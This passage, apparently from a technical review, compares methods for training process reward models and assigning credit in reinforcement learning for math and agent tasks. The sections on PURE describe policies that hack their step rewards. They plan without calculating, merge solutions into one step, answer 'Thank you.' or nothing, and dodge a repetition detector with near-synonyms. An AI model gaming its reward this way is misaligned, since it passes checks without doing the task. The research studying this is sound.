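Jia and colleagues compared their weakest-link method with five others on two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset of 445,000 chains. The weakest-link PRM and the implicit PRM, which represents uniform attribution, were trained only on whether each final answer was right. The Math-Shepherd PRM and PQM used the rollout labels in the dataset. OmegaPRM and SCAN need their own rollouts, so Jia and colleagues generated these for the same problems and kept the amount of data similar. The table gives F1 scores for finding the first error, with separate columns for the four collections on the 7B model.

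| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average, 7B | Average, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| PQM (causal, ranked) | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.2 |
| Implicit (uniform) | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| OmegaPRM (causal) | 44.8 | 37.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| SCAN (causal) | 60.6 | 33.9 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
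| Math-Shepherd (causal) | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 | 21.8 |

The weakest-link PRM has the highest average on both base models, but it leads PQM by only 2.1 points on the 7B model. If the test chains are treated as a random sample, each 7B average has a standard error of about one point, and Jia and colleagues report only one score per method, so luck could explain the difference. PQM is also not purely causal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that PQM organises a chain around the first error and in effect treats everything afterwards as invalid, as the weakest-link rule does.

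At 7B, the weakest-link PRM's lead comes from the easier problems. On the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, it averages 23.1, behind PQM at 26.5 and the implicit PRM at 24.3. The pattern reverses with the 3B model, where the weakest-link PRM ranks first on every collection except GSM8K, on which it scores 48.4 and the implicit PRM scores 54.8.

### False alarms and missed errors

Detectors with similar F1 scores can behave very differently, so the next table separates the two accuracies on Omni-MATH for the 7B model. The last column gives a calculated baseline, which is the share of first errors that a detector would locate by flagging steps at random, just often enough to accept the same share of correct chains. This baseline is (1 − b)/8, where b is the share of correct chains accepted, assuming that chains have eight steps and the first error is equally likely at each step.

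| Method | First errors located | Correct chains accepted | Located by random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 11.3% | 84.6% | 1.9% |
| PQM | 14.8% | 71.4% | 3.6% |
| Implicit | 24.1% | 26.1% | 9.2% |
| OmegaPRM | 11.5% | 46.1% | 6.7% |
| SCAN | 3.6% | 90.0% | 1.3% |
| Math-Shepherd | 4.2% | 91.3% | 1.1% |

The implicit PRM has the best F1 on this collection, but it wrongly flags almost three of every four correct chains. It locates errors about 2.6 times as often as random flagging would, compared with about six times for the weakest-link PRM. The weakest-link PRM is therefore more selective, but its F1 is lower because it flags too little. The Math-Shepherd PRM accepts nearly all chains, including 91.3% of the correct ones, and finds the first error in only about 32 of the 759 faulty ones.

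Both results fit the predictions, though the result for the uniform rule fits less well on the smaller model. With the 3B model, the implicit PRM accepted 82.4% of the correct GSM8K chains and 57.7% of the correct Omni-MATH chains, so the uniform rule doesn't always raise false alarms on most correct chains.

A PRM's F1 score can depend more on how readily it flags steps than on how well it tells good steps from bad ones. On Omni-MATH, the weakest-link PRM built on the 3B model has an F1 of 29.4, well above the larger one's 19.9. It locates 20.7% of the errors but accepts only 50.6% of the correct chains. By the same calculation, it locates errors at about 3.3 times the random rate, so its higher F1 probably comes from flagging more steps rather than from judging Olympiad mathematics better.

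The comparison depends partly on how the settings were chosen. Jia and colleagues tuned the weakest-link temperature with the 7B model on the MATH part of ProcessBench. They also used MATH to choose, for each base model, the score below which PQM, OmegaPRM and the implicit PRM flag a step. The Math-Shepherd and SCAN PRMs had no such adjustment, although both flag steps so rarely on hard problems that a stricter cut-off might have raised their F1. Leaving out MATH reduces the weakest-link lead over PQM on the 7B model from 2.1 points to 1.0. The 3B result is stronger evidence because they reused the 7B temperature, and the weakest-link PRM still led by 6.7 points.

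Other researchers tune differently. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses GSM8K to select both the cut-off for each model and the way of reading its scores. One option is to judge a step by how much the score changes from the previous step. This comes closer to measuring the step's effect than using the score itself does. Comparisons between tables from different papers are therefore rough.

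Jia and colleagues also ran all five rival methods themselves. For OmegaPRM they used an open-source reimplementation because there was no official code, and for SCAN they sampled 16 answers per question to measure the completer's success rate. Their average of 27.8 for Math-Shepherd is close to an independent result. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports 28.9 for a PRM trained on the same dataset from the same 7B model. It also reports 31.2 and 31.3 for two public implicit PRMs, close to Jia and colleagues' 32.5 despite different training. These figures suggest that the comparison didn't handicap those two rivals, but they don't test the weakest-link result itself.

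### Choosing among finished answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem and the PRM picks one. Jia and colleagues tested the 7B PRMs this way on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They used solutions from three models of different ability, with N = 8, 32 and 64. The last column gives the average of the nine results.

| Method | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best-of-N |
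|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 40.2 | 55.2% |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| Majority vote | | 50.2% |
| Implicit | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1% |

The weakest-link PRM still comes first, but its lead over SCAN shrinks from 11 points to one, or about five problems in 500. Math-Shepherd rises from last place to third, overtaking PQM. The weakest-link PRM leads for all three models at N = 32 and N = 64, but for none of them at N = 8. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing from 64 solutions gives the right answer on 71.4% of problems, only four problems more than a majority vote.

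A PRM that can't locate errors can still do well at best-of-N selection by recognising wrong final answers. The selection also depends on how the step scores are combined into a chain score. Jia and colleagues followed the original papers, multiplying the step scores for each of the weakest-link, Math-Shepherd and SCAN PRMs and taking the minimum for the other three.

That choice may have worsened the results of some rollout-trained PRMs, because the success rate after the last step already covers the whole chain. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* found that, for PRMs trained on rollouts, the last score selected answers markedly better than the product or the minimum. The product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels from human annotators or a language-model judge. The best-of-N results therefore reflect both the rule and the aggregation used with it.

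### Rollouts, judges and human labels

The same work also compares three sources of step labels on one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The first PRM learned from 860,000 chains labelled by rollouts. The second learned from the same chains, with every step judged by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The third learned from about 264,000 samples of PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Right answers, best-of-8 |
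|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labellers | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even though there were the fewest of them, and they generalized from MATH problems to harder ones. Rollout labels were best only on GSM8K. The order reverses for best-of-8 selection across seven sets of problems, but all three results are within one point of each other and below the 66.2% scored by majority vote. Cheng and colleagues found a similar split by difficulty when choosing among 1,024 solutions. Their PRM, trained on human labels, picked a right answer on 62.6% of MATH problems, against 58.1% for an earlier PRM trained by the Math-Shepherd approach. On GSM8K the earlier PRM was ahead, 93.0% to 91.6%. The two PRMs used different base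 models and aggregation methods, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

The model judge can also apply the weakest-link rule without learning from final answers, because it judges every step directly. On the same chains, it gave an F1 6.4 points higher than rollouts did. However, the knowledge of what makes a step wrong then comes from a model about ten times as large as the PRM. Ding and colleagues describe such approaches as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a smaller one.

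Improving the data raised the average about as much as changing the rule did. On the Math-Shepherd data, replacing causal attribution with weakest-link learning raised the average from 27.8 to 40.2. Keeping causal attribution, with its rollout labels, but using more chains, harder problems and stronger completers raised it from 28.9 to 40.1. Weakest-link learning takes much less compute because it needs no rollouts, but neither study tried it on the better data, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

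The two sets of rollout labels also produced opposite faults, with one PRM too lenient and the other too strict. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd accepted 93.8% of correct chains and located 7.4% of first errors, while the PRM trained on the 860,000 newer chains accepted 41.3% and located 12.7%. Causal attribution can produce either fault, depending on the completer.

Changing how rollouts were converted into labels did not solve the problem. In an earlier trial by the same team, PRMs trained on hard and soft labels both averaged 40.2. Requiring more of the eight rollouts to succeed before a step counted as correct made the PRM worse, and the best rule was still to count a step as correct if any rollout succeeded. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) instead rewards steps for moving the model towards the known answer, and reports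 a consistently higher F1 on ProcessBench than with rollout rewards. The weak results for causal attribution may therefore partly reflect how researchers estimate a step's effect.

ProcessBench includes 521 chains that reach the right answer despite a flawed step, and these test the prediction about cancelling errors. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd located the error in only about 19 of them, or 4%, while the PRM trained on human labels located between 28% and 50% in each collection. Causal attribution has an advantage on these chains in principle, because rollouts from the flawed step can fail. But an error that didn't change the original answer is likely to leave the rollouts' answers unchanged too, so at least one rollout usually succeeds and the hard label marks the flawed step as correct.

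These chains also help explain why the best-of-8 ranking reversed. A strict PRM gives a low score to a right answer with a flawed derivation and may choose another solution with a wrong answer. Its best-of-N result then drops because it detected a real error. Four widely used PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and the two implicit ones, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs had come to behave partly like outcome reward models.

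### Errors that the model corrects

ProcessBench records only the first error, so it says little about how a PRM treats a correction. Gan and colleagues designed a PRM for this case. For each step it estimates two probabilities, that the step breaks a valid chain (a) and that it repairs a faulty one (b). If p is the probability that the chain was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

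p′ = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose p is 0.98 before the model writes 60 − 12 = 42, a step with a = 0.95 and b = 0.02. Then p falls to about 0.05. If the model next replaces 42 with 48, a step with a = 0.02 and b = 0.90, p rises back to about 0.90. Under the product rule, p could never recover. The formula reduces to that rule when b is always zero, because p is then the product of the factors 1 − a.

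Gan and colleagues trained this PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of chains labelled only on their final answers. When guiding a search for solutions, it beat Qwen's 7B PRM by an average of 5.6%. This doesn't show that it recognises corrections, since a search can improve for other reasons. PRM800K's labellers mostly stopped at the first error, so the human labels include few examples of repairs. The PRM must therefore learn to recognise repairs largely from final answers, but a right answer alone can't distinguish a chain with a repaired error from a chain with no errors.

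Another solution is to judge each step after reading the later ones. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model to do this, using its own verdicts on the earlier steps as well. Adding the later steps reduced the share of cases where the model put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7% in their tests. They attribute this largely to detours that later steps justified. But a verdict that depends on later steps no longer measures only validity as the weakest-link rule defines it. The method also takes more compute during a search, because the model has to finish a solution before it can judge any step in it.

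### The best detectors in 2026

PRMs that learn only from final answers detect wrong steps far less well than the best available detectors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* combined rollouts with a model judge to train PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters, which scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. The 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM scored 75.8. Its reported lead of 5.4 points is over a PRM that scored 70.4. The same table includes a PRM that scored 74.3 and omits the higher-scoring 72-billion-parameter PRM.

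General models used as critics can score higher still. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, reached 87.9 without being trained as a PRM. The 4-billion-parameter judge that Fan and colleagues trained from final-answer labels reached 85.2, more than twice the 7-billion-parameter weakest-link PRM's score. The judge's result is stronger evidence for reasoning before giving a verdict than for any particular way of assigning credit to steps.

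*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a PRM without even final-answer labels, using a language model's own assessments of the chains. The PRM scored 8 F1 points higher on GSM8K and 14 higher on OlympiadBench than the same kind of model used directly as a judge. Language models evidently already have much of the ability to find errors, and the training signal may mainly determine how well a PRM uses it.

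High scores on ProcessBench don't carry over to harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. A step passes only if it is correct, sufficiently justified and not derived from an earlier mistake. The table gives F1 scores for judging whether a whole solution is correct and for locating the first error.

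| Detector | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.6 | 32.5 |

The 72-billion-parameter PRM fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3. According to Pandit and colleagues, the weaker detectors fail because they mark nearly every step as correct, much as the Math-Shepherd PRM did on Omni-MATH. Even strong models were much better at recognising a faulty solution than at locating its first error, by 20 points for GPT-5 and 38 for gpt-oss-20B. GPT-5 wrote some of the solutions it judged. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

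In Hard2Verify, 78.5% of the samples are open-ended tasks, often proofs, with no short answer for a program to check. To use any of the three rules on such problems, researchers would need a source of outcome labels other than final answers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead has a model rewrite a proof into separate modules and check each one. On Hard2Verify, this method flagged every labelled error in about as many proofs as its baseline did, and on a second test built from research papers it did so more often than the baseline.

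Outside mathematics, the evidence concerns general models more than the three rules. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the first-error test to logic and science, using the same F1 score. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests models on the records of agents that use tools. GPT-5.2 judged 70.1% of steps correctly on average but found the first error in 58.3% of cases. This gap was wider on harder tasks. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's step accuracy fell by 2.9% and its first-error accuracy by 16.8% from a set of questions that required combining facts to a more demanding set for general assistants.

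## What each rule does to a model trained with it

An error detector scores chains that another model has already written, whereas a policy in training keeps writing new ones, and every update makes highly rewarded text more likely. If a PRM overrates some kind of text, the policy will produce more and more of it, even if that text was too rare in the PRM's tests to affect its score. The PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained on human step labels scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, one point above the best PRM in the benchmark's original results, but policies trained with it as the only source of reward ended up answering math problems with "Thank you."

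### Adding up step scores or taking the worst

Reinforcement learning usually judges a step by its return, the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. Cheng and colleagues argue that this sum is the main reason policies learn to exploit PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the worst remaining step instead. If rₜ is the PRM's score for step t and w is the lowest-scored of the n steps, the return is

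Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Their PRM gives positive scores to steps that look right and negative scores to steps that look wrong. The table shows both kinds of return, calculated from invented scores for the faulty apple chain. It leaves out the baseline, which is based on other answers to the same question and is subtracted from each return during training.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
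|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Return, sum | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Return, minimum | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Return, temperature 1 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.23 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The sum gives the plan a return of 1.5 even though the attempt failed, because the four good scores outweigh the bad one. The minimum blames the plan and the correct multiplication as much as the false subtraction, on the grounds that they led to it. PURE therefore doesn't single out the faulty step as a detector should. As with uniform attribution, the plan escapes lasting blame only if other answers that contain it turn out well. But the steps after the subtraction get a return of zero, so PURE doesn't blame the valid division 42 ÷ 6 = 7, which uniform attribution always does.

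To implement this, Cheng and colleagues change only the rewards:

rᵢ* = [exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)] × rᵢ.

The factor in square brackets is the softmax weighting that Jia and colleagues use for pooling, with the sign reversed so that the lowest score gets the most weight. At the training temperature, T = 0.1, step 3 gets more than 99.9% of the weight. The new rewards are about −0.7 for step 3 and zero for the others, and summing them as usual gives the returns in the third row. The last row shows the softer version at temperature 1, where the false subtraction gets the most blame and the steps before it get less.

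Summed and minimum returns create different incentives for answer length. Ten extra remarks scoring 0.8 each would add 8 to the plan's summed return. Extra steps cannot raise the minimum, which stays within the range of the PRM's scores however long the chain becomes.

### PURE in training

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems from MATH, with eight answers per problem. One version of the training used only answer checks, another used only process rewards, and a third combined process rewards with answer checks for a tenth of the problems.

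With summed rewards, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, with or without answer checks. By step 80, the average score on five sets of competition-level problems had fallen to about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as training with answer checks alone in about 30% as many steps. The table gives the averages for the minimum with and without AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. The averages without AMC23 are calculated from the separate scores.

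| Base model | Tests | Answer checks | Process rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All five | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| | Without AMC23 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All five | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| | Without AMC23 | 41.0 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | All five | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| | Without AMC23 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 40.4 |

The published average of 49.3 seems to be wrong, because the five scores behind it average 48.3, the same as for answer checks alone. The combination's five-point lead on this model comes almost entirely from AMC23, where it solved 33 problems and the other two versions solved 24 each. The results on the other two models are better evidence for mixing the two rewards than this headline result, because the combination leads answer checks there by more than three points even without AMC23.

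Each result comes from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) in its run, so a later collapse doesn't lower a method's score. The PRM also provided information from human step labels, which the answer checks didn't have. The experiment therefore tests the minimum as a way to use step scores, not as a way to learn them from final answers.

The temperature seems to matter. In shorter runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 45.6 at a temperature of 0.1 and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1. But the five scores averaged to get 45.6 are identical to those listed elsewhere for process rewards alone, so one of the two entries is probably mislabelled.

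Weakest-link credit assignment delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At step 270 of the run that used only process rewards, the share of correct answers fell sharply while the reward from the process reward model (PRM) kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on the PRM.

### How policies exploit step scores

With summed rewards, the policy learned to plan without solving the problem. In one example, it answered a trigonometry problem with seven steps, each under its own heading, about which identities to apply, and never calculated a value. Planning steps are easy to get right and earned high scores, while every calculation risked a low one.

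Another form of hacking came from the baseline. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the other answers' average reward per step once for every step, so answers with more steps lost more reward. The PRM used blank lines to separate steps, so the policy stopped writing them and put its whole solution into one step. A PRM can't locate an error within a one-step chain. Computing the baseline per token instead of per step removed the incentive to write fewer steps.

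When trained on the minimum step score without answer checks, the policy eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it doesn't mark a polite remark as an error even if no solution follows. Weakest-link attribution has the same flaw, because an empty chain contains no invalid step. This hardly matters in a benchmark, where every chain attempts the problem, but in training, writing nothing becomes the safest way to avoid a mistake.

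Checking some final answers closes this gap, because "Thank you." would be marked wrong. But in a run with both rewards and double weight on the PRM, the policy began to produce long, repetitive answers that still passed the check. The first ones appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. Cheng and colleagues tried marking answers wrong when a program detected this repetition, but the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the program missed.

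Uniform attribution makes this kind of failure easy because it gives every token of a right answer the same credit, including repeated ones. It is harder to exploit in other ways because a policy gets no credit without the right answer. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an implicit PRM, averaged 48.9 on the same five tests, but Cheng and colleagues note that such training still relies heavily on answer checks.

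### Detours and corrections

Suppose the model writes 60 − 12 = 42 in step 3, corrects it to 48 in step 4 and reaches $16. If step 3 still has the lowest PRM score, PURE penalizes steps 1 to 3 and gives the correction a return of zero. The policy learns to avoid the mistake, but only an answer check would reward it for the correction.

In *Step-GRPO*, Li and colleagues tested their objection that using the minimum step score overemphasises detours. Their comparison uses the minimum as a single score for the whole chain, which GRPO then assigns to every token. It therefore doesn't test PURE, which gives different returns to steps before and after the worst one.

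The alternative is a weighted average of the step scores. Each step's weight depends on its own score plus a bonus of 1/√(i + 1), where i counts the steps from 0. In training runs with five aggregation formulas, the model trained with the weighted average ended with higher accuracy and shorter answers than those trained with the minimum, the mean or the maximum. Training with the maximum barely improved the model.

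The formula gives more weight to steps with higher scores, so an error barely lowers the result. Suppose a chain has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, where the 0.1 belongs to the false subtraction. At the temperature of 0.3 that Li and colleagues used, the weighted average is about 0.88. If the subtraction were correct and also scored 0.9, the average would rise only to about 0.89, while the minimum would rise from 0.1 to 0.8. The new formula penalises detours very little because it gives little weight to bad steps of any kind, so most of the penalty for mistakes has to come from a separate reward for the right answer.

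Li and colleagues also divide the average by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps. Five steps scoring 0.8 each therefore earn 0.39, while twenty earn 0.26. This divisor alone could explain much of the reduction in length, so the comparison is weak evidence about how best to treat a detour. The objection is still reasonable, because penalizing a corrected mistake as much as an uncorrected one gives a model little incentive to explore an uncertain approach.

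### Crediting steps for their effect

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced VinePPO, which uses rollouts to train the policy itself. It modifies PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in an answer. VinePPO instead estimates this value with rollouts from intermediate prefixes. Zhang reports that it improved on PPO on GSM8K and MATH, but according to *Step-GRPO*, such methods need more than 20 times as many rollouts as answer checking.

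In *Rewarding Progress*, published the same year, Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success. This avoids one kind of reward hacking. Suppose the success rate is 0.80 after the multiplication 4 × 15 = 60, and stays there while the model writes "So there are 60 apples" ten times. These repetitions would add 8 to the summed return if each step's reward were the success rate, but they add nothing when the reward is the change in that rate. If a PRM estimates the rates, however, a policy can still increase its return by ending with text that the PRM scores too highly.

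Later methods were designed to make estimates with less compute. Zhang's survey describes one that splits a chain wherever the reasoning turns to a new subproblem, and another that branches the chain only at points where the model could have taken a different path. A third, SPRO, removes one step at a time and measures how much less likely the right answer becomes. Its developers report 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO.

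Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, also measure the effect of removing text, but use it to adjust uniform credit. For each calculation or sentence s, they replace the text with placeholder tokens and compute

I(s) = log P(answer | full reasoning) − log P(answer | reasoning without s).

This takes one pass through the model instead of a new completion. The method rescales the values within each answer into weights from 0.5 to 4, which multiply the ordinary advantage. In the earlier group of eight apple answers, every token of a wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. If the false subtraction has the largest effect on the answer and the plan has the smallest, each token of the subtraction now gets −2.31 and each token of the plan gets −0.29.

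The causal weights change the size of each step's update but not its direction, which still depends on the final answer. They also don't measure validity. In a wrong chain, a step's weight depends on how much it affected the wrong answer, so the valid division 42 ÷ 6 = 7 can get as much extra blame as the subtraction. Khandoga and colleagues found that steps had nearly the same average effect in right and wrong answers, and they acknowledge that a step can be very important for producing a wrong answer.

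The experiments tested the method on GSM8K with three small models, each trained three times from different random seeds. One control reversed the weights, and another assigned them at random. The table gives accuracy on the test set after 500 steps.

| Model | Weighted by effect | Uniform | Random weights | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3% | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
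| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The gains over uniform credit are 0.8 to 1.1 points, or 10 to 15 problems out of 1,319. At the final step, only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B is statistically significant (p = 0.002). The reversed weights did worse than uniform credit on all three models, which is good evidence that the measured effects are informative. The results with random weights make it unlikely that the gains came just from larger updates.

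The extra passes made training 32–74% slower, but the weighted models reached the uniform models' final accuracy after 100 to 225 of the 500 steps. The method may therefore save time for a developer who stops training at that point.

The importance measure strongly favours calculations. Text with several linked equations made up 28.3% of the most important passages and only 2.5% of the least important, while setting up an equation was more common among the least important. In the resampling results of Bogdan and colleagues, by contrast, plans had larger effects than calculations. The results probably differ because masking leaves the later steps in place. Once the apple chain contains 60, 48 and 8, the model no longer needs the plan to find the answer, although it might never have written those numbers without the plan. Weights based on masking may therefore give too little credit to good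 planning.

The method did not help on programming problems. After 250 steps, the weighted model passed 51.3% of them and the uniform one 54.2%. Khandoga and colleagues suggest that a program needs many parts to be correct at once, so no single passage stands out. Their software also looked only for arithmetic and sentence boundaries, so it would have missed loops and function calls.

### Repairing a step and continuing

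On very hard problems, reweighting steps can't help because almost every answer is wrong. *InT* (2026) reports that a model starting from the question alone found at least one right answer for only 40 of 334 problems, and that 0.0984% of its attempts succeeded. At that rate, at least 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain no right answer, and a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from them.

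*InT* has the model compare its own failed chain with a reference solution, list the steps that may be wrong and propose a replacement for one of them. New rollouts then continue from the replacement. For the faulty apple chain, the model would keep steps 1 and 2, change the subtraction to 60 − 12 = 48 and complete the solution from there. Rollouts from such repairs solved more of the hard problems, and earned a higher average reward, than rollouts from the question, with or without a hint. They also did better than rollouts from repairs that the model proposed without seeing a reference solution.

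This method combines weakest-link and causal attribution: the model judges which step is invalid and replaces it, and rollouts then test whether the repair helps. The model keeps the correct opening of a failed attempt, which uniform attribution would have penalised. But the method needs a written solution for each problem, which is much more than a final-answer label. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the model chose the first error, since replacing a valid step with a strong hint could raise the success rate.

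### Uniform credit with a second signal

Developers can also keep uniform credit and add a more specific signal. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that answers business questions with database searches and other tools. The agent doesn't change during training, but a small policy learns how much of each tool's output to keep when the record of the work grows too long. If the policy discards something useful, the agent has to call the tool again.

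The penalty for such repeated calls has two parts. The first is an equal share for each tool output present at the time, so a penalty of 0.12 with three outputs gives each −0.04. The second is a trained model's prediction of how much penalty the policy would have avoided by keeping a particular output in full. Lin and colleagues use only the equal shares for the first 20 episodes, while the predictions are still poor, and then phase in the second part. If the predictions are useless, the policy still receives a rough but correct penalty.

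The combination raised the agent's success rate by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points over uniform credit alone, depending on how the system shortened the text. Lin and colleagues also reran the agent from saved points with one output kept in full, and the predicted effect had the right sign in 84% of cases. Few studies of credit assignment check their causal estimates against real interventions. However, the decisions concern stored tool outputs rather than reasoning steps, and a saved database session is easier to restart under controlled conditions than a chain of reasoning.

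Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, take the second signal from a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For every step of an agent's attempt, they ask it whether the step made progress. If p is the answer for one step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the attempts at the task, the step's advantage becomes

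GRPO advantage + w × (p − μ) / max(σ, 0.1),

where w sets the strength of the second signal. Suppose all eight attempts at a household task fail, so the GRPO advantage is zero. If μ is 0.20, σ is 0.25 and w is 1, opening the right cupboard with p = 0.90 gets +2.8, and a pointless repetition with p = 0.05 gets −0.6. At the start of training, all the attempts failed for 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks, so this information was valuable.

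The combination raised a small Qwen model's success rate from 66.3% with GRPO alone to 90.0% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. These gains are far larger than those from span masking on GSM8K, but they come from different tasks and a different source of information. The commercial model adds information from its own training about what counts as progress, and its input includes whether the attempt succeeded.

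In one test, Fan and colleagues replaced the commercial model's judgements with a simple rule. A step earned 1 if it was valid, had some effect and didn't repeat an earlier step with the same result, and 0 otherwise. The agent soon made fewer useless moves of the kinds the rule could detect, but it spent more time looking around and checking what it was carrying. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded in 11.4% of tasks, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the commercial model's judgements. Each figure comes from one run, but the differences are large.

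Training can also go wrong when every step is judged correctly. In the online shop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases deserve low scores, while its searches are mostly sensible. Comparing all steps with one average then teaches the agent to keep searching and buy less. Fan and colleagues avoided this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. PURE's summed training had the same problem, and the policy learned to plan without solving. If a necessary kind of step often goes wrong and easier steps score well, a policy can raise its average score by avoiding the necessary one.

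### What training recipes use

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose a way to assign credit. Of these, 21 concern reasoning and most of the rest concern agents. Training in practice has changed less than the research. *Step-GRPO* describes the use of PRMs in reinforcement learning as limited compared with GRPO-style methods in commercial applications. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with uniform credit, listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. These accounts date from 2025 or early 2026 and don't establish how companies train their newest models.

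Zhang suggests that uniform credit works tolerably well for reasoning because a single answer may run to thousands of tokens but contain only a few critical decisions, which averaging over many answers can still pick out. For an agent that takes 100 turns before it gets any reward, he estimates that the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise. A developer training a model on short mathematical problems may therefore gain only a point or so from finer credit, while accepting slower training or a PRM that the policy can exploit. Developers of agents have more to gain, but fewer reliable ways to check whether an intermediate step was right.
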